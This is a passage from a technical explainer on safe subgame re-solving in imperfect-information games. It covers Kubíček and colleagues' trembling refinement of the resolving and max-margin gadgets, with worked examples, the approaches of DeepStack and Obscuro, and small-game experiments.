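Kubíček and colleagues fix this with a refinement they call gadget game sequential equilibrium. At each choice the gadget adds for the opponent, every action a must be played with probability at least ε × p(a), where p is a prior fixed in advance and positive for every action. The refined equilibrium is the limit of the equilibria under this constraint as ε goes to zero.

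In the three-state game, an opponent in state 1 or 2 now enters with at least a small probability, so the solver's side benefits from raising the smaller of its two averages. The two averages are equal at x = 2/3, which is the optimal strategy. The result is the same for any prior and in either gadget.

The opponent needs to tremble only at the gadget's entrance. The gadget's opening chance move already accounts for chance and for the solver's earlier play, so only the opponent's choice at the entrance can give a starting position zero weight. Once every start has some weight, the solver has to guarantee as much as it can against the prior's mixture of starts. The solver may still play badly after the opponent makes a further mistake inside the subgame, as it can in any Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't lower that guarantee. A program that re-solves at each decision also builds a new gadget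 after such a mistake.

The paper proves that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium guarantees the solver's side at least as much from each of the opponent's starting information sets. A search limited to refined equilibria therefore always includes at least one of the best solutions. However, the proof relies on choosing a suitable prior, so a particular prior may still give a poor result.

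The forfeit game is an example. If the trembles into heads and tails are equally likely, the solver's side maximises

(h − f) + (t − f) = 1 − 3f.

Trembles eliminate forfeiting but don't determine the choice between heads and tails. Exploitability can be anything from 0 to 0.5, compared with a worst case of 1 without trembles. The opponent has no move left after the guess, so it cannot respond within the subgame to a solver that always guesses heads.

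### Changing the solver

Either kind of solver needs only a small change. The linear program for an ordinary equilibrium maximises f·w, where w lists the values at the opponent's information sets and f picks out those at the start of the game. The refined version maximises

(f + εp)·w

under the same constraints. It adds a small reward for the value of the subgame from each of the opponent's starting information sets, even those where the opponent would rather opt out.

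This resembles the program for one-sided QPE, but checking the answer is easier because here ε appears only in the objective, and only to the first power. A solution that is optimal both at the chosen ε and at zero is optimal at every value in between, so the program only has to check its answer at zero.

For CFR, Kubíček and colleagues adapt the 2017 method of adding trembles to regret matching. At each of the opponent's added choices, the probability of an action is

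σ(a) = (1 − ε) × s(a) + ε × p(a),

where regret matching chooses s. The conversion of regrets is the same as in the 2017 method, except that it weights the actions by p instead of equally.

The solver's side then continues to learn how to play from every start, though slowly where the opponent enters only by trembling.

### Using the blueprint as the prior

The simplest prior treats all the opponent's starts as equally likely. Kubíček and colleagues recommend a prior proportional to how often an opponent following the blueprint would reach the subgame with each piece of private information. In their experiments, they raise any value below 0.001 to 0.001, because the blueprint may give some starts zero probability.

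This prior combines unsafe solving with the guarantee of the resolving gadget. If the new strategy does better than the opt-out amounts everywhere, the opponent enters the subgame only by trembling, with hands in the proportions the blueprint predicts. The solver then optimizes against the same mixture of hands as in unsafe solving, but its strategy can't violate the opt-out limits.

In Coin Toss, unsafe solving always guesses Heads because the blueprint's opponent plays on more often with heads. When the resolving gadget uses the blueprint as prior, the solver guesses Heads 75% of the time, the most the opt-out limits allow. The resulting strategy's exploitability is $0.50, the same as the blueprint's. The limits prevent the harm that unsafe solving would have done, but a misleading prior still leads the solver to the most exploitable of the gadget's solutions.

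In the max-margin gadget, the opponent cannot opt out and must choose an entrance. It enters where it loses least, with a probability much larger than any tremble, so the prior affects play only at the other entrances. The choice of prior therefore matters more in the resolving gadget.

### How max-margin can exclude the best strategy

Researchers long regarded max-margin solving as an improvement on the resolving gadget. It did better in the large flop and turn games that Brown and Sandholm tested. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports an even larger difference in margins: about 101 chips for max-margin solving, 9 for the resolving gadget and −519 for unsafe solving, with a big blind of 100 chips.

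However, max-margin solving maximises the smallest margin, so it is bound to do well when methods are compared on that measure. Moravcik and colleagues proved that a larger margin guarantees a larger improvement in exploitability if the opponent's best reply reaches the subgame. This guarantee is only a lower bound, so a strategy with a smaller margin can still be less exploitable.

Another of the paper's games has the same three states and hidden information, but different payoffs. The solver's side wins nothing if the choices differ and the amounts below if they match.

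| State | Both play heads | Both play tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal strategy always plays heads in state 1 and plays heads a quarter of the time in states 2 and 3. It guarantees 5/6. The blueprint makes the mistake of always playing tails in state 1, which reduces the guarantee to 1/6. (The paper's appendix misprints some of the probabilities for both three-state games, but its payoffs and values agree with these strategies.)

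In the max-margin gadget, the opponent enters through state 3, where the solver has the least room to improve. The solver can raise its guarantee there from 1/4 to 1/2, but only by playing heads half the time. It can't tell state 3 from state 2, so it must use the same mixture in state 2, where tails is worth much more. Every max-margin solution therefore gives up some of the game's value.

The resolving gadget only requires the new strategy to be no worse than the blueprint from any starting point. The optimal strategy meets this requirement, and the solver finds it if the opponent is equally likely to tremble into the subgame at either of its two information sets.

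| Strategy | Heads in state 1 | Heads in states 2 and 3 | Smallest margin | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Max-margin with trembles | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/18 |
| Resolving with trembles | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Max-margin solving still improves greatly on this blueprint. Without trembles, the resolving gadget could have returned the blueprint itself, so the advantage of resolving here depends on the refinement.

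Previously, the usual explanation for cases where the resolving gadget did better was that programs often estimate values inaccurately. With bad estimates, there may be no way to satisfy all the opt-out limits, and the guarantee then fails. The three-state game shows that max-margin solving can also do worse when the program solves to the end of the game with exact values.

### What DeepStack and Obscuro did

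The designers of two strong programs had already found reasons to use the resolving gadget. Moravčík and colleagues report that it outperformed max-margin solving in early tests of DeepStack. They also sped up re-solving at DeepStack's first action in each betting round by using estimates of the opponent's hands.

If the opponent had already acted in the round, DeepStack's gadget dealt the opponent's hand from a mix of 90% the estimate and 10% a uniform distribution. This preserves the safety guarantee, because every hand is still possible. But it doesn't fix the fault, since a hand with which the opponent always opts out has no effect on the solver's play, however often the gadget deals it.

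If DeepStack was first to act, it used a riskier version of the gadget that forced the opponent, with probability 0.9, to enter with a hand drawn from the estimate. This works like a very large tremble that never shrinks, and it gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. Kubíček and colleagues note that DeepStack's approach doesn't generally converge to their refined equilibrium.

Obscuro builds both gadgets on one shared game tree. It uses max-margin solving if the opponent in the resolving gadget always opts out, and the resolving gadget otherwise. It can switch several times while choosing one move. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, this prevents the program from being too pessimistic in situations it did not anticipate. When Obscuro can't satisfy every limit, max-margin solving optimizes only for the worst start, while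 the resolving gadget accounts for all the violated limits.

The rule also helps with unreached play. Obscuro switches to max-margin solving when the opponent always opts out. At that point the resolving gadget can no longer distinguish a good strategy from a mediocre one, but max-margin solving often can. Max-margin solving has a bias, but Obscuro uses it instead of adding trembles.

The fault can also slow a neural network's training. In later work on re-solving by Kubicek and colleagues, a small temporary network learns when the opponent should enter the subgame, and the program scales each training update by the probability of entry. The main network therefore learns slowly when the opponent mostly opts out. They suggest this as one reason unsafe solving often won more in their large games. In small games, however, the resolving gadget reduced the exploitability of weak blueprints more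 than unsafe solving did. They attribute this partly to a learning rule that tends to keep every action's probability above zero, much as trembles do.

They did not use max-margin solving, because it starts with the opponent choosing among all its possible information sets. A network would need a list of those sets in advance, and nobody knows that list in a large game. The resolving gadget adds only a choice between two actions.

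### When every solution is bad

Adding trembles can only select among the gadget's solutions, and sometimes none of them is good. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent chooses first and the blueprint always plays Rock without seeing that choice. An opponent who chose Scissors loses 1 against the blueprint, so safe re-solving must ensure that Scissors still loses 1. Always playing Rock is the only strategy that does this, so it is the only solution of both gadgets, even though an opponent who chooses Paper beats it every time.

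The limits are too strict because they protect the blueprint's result against a choice that no sensible opponent would make. The gifts used in reach solving would fix this example. An opponent who chooses Scissors gives up 2 compared with choosing Paper, and one who chooses Rock gives up 1. Adding these gifts raises all three opt-out amounts to 1, and max-margin solving then plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. Kubíček and colleagues did not combine their refinement with reach solving, which they left for future work.

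Another remedy keeps the opponent's earlier alternatives in the game that the program solves. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calls this the full gadget. The program solves a larger part of the game with each re-solve, so the total work grows with the square of the game's length instead of in proportion to it. To keep the size manageable, the program needs a value function to estimate what the earlier alternatives are worth, and Kubíček and colleagues point out that these are hard to train.

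### Experiments on small games

Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and liar's dice with one four-sided die per player. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and made 20 more with random action probabilities. They then re-solved every subgame starting at a fixed point in the game (in Leduc, after the shared card appeared) and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy.

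The experiments compared no prior, a uniform prior and a blueprint prior in both gadgets, using CFR with CFR+ updates, 5,000 iterations and an ε of 0.001. They also included unsafe solving and the best strategy possible without changing play before the subgames.

Adding a prior never made the strategy more exploitable overall and often made it less so, in some cases by more than half. The resolving gadget benefited most. Max-margin solving was often better without a prior, as earlier researchers had found, but the resolving gadget did better in Leduc once a prior was added. A linear programming solver gave similar results, so the improvement doesn't depend on CFR.

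The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior performed about as well as unsafe solving on poor blueprints and, unlike unsafe solving, kept its guarantee on good ones. These results fit the method's design, because a poor blueprint leaves loose limits that let the solver prepare for the predicted hands much as unsafe solving does, while a good blueprint leaves little room for harmful changes.

CFR needed more iterations to converge with trembles. When it was stopped early, though, the results were no worse than without a prior, so using a prior doesn't seem to hurt a program with little time.

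### Head-to-head play with limited lookahead

A second experiment used larger games, seven-card Goofspiel and liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player. The programs re-solved at every decision but looked only one move ahead. Beyond that, a trained value function treated the rest of the game as a single choice in which each player picked one of ten strategies. The researchers trained ten such functions and used a larger ε of 0.02.

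They could not use exploitability to rank the methods at this size, so they played the methods against each other and ranked each by its win rate against its hardest opponent. In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and max-margin solving did poorly with every prior. In liar's dice, the results were reversed. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both games.

This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because a specially prepared opponent might beat a method that none of the others could. It is still useful because real programs must also re-solve repeatedly with imperfect values.

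Kubíček and colleagues did not test the refinement in full-size Texas hold'em or in Fog of War chess. They also left open how well it works with knowledge-limited methods like Obscuro's, which consider only part of the subgame. The number of starts could matter in hold'em, where an opponent can hold more than a thousand hands after the first shared cards. Many of those hands might enter only through trembles, and the experiments don't show how many iterations CFR would need to learn good play against all of them.

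Li and Huang show that the standard gadget has a further problem with three or more players, because it leaves out how the other opponents' earlier play affects which hands are likely. In three-player Kuhn poker, weighting each starting state by every player's blueprint probabilities reduced the share of harmful updates from 29% to 20%. They also found that no single set of starting weights is right for all the opponents.
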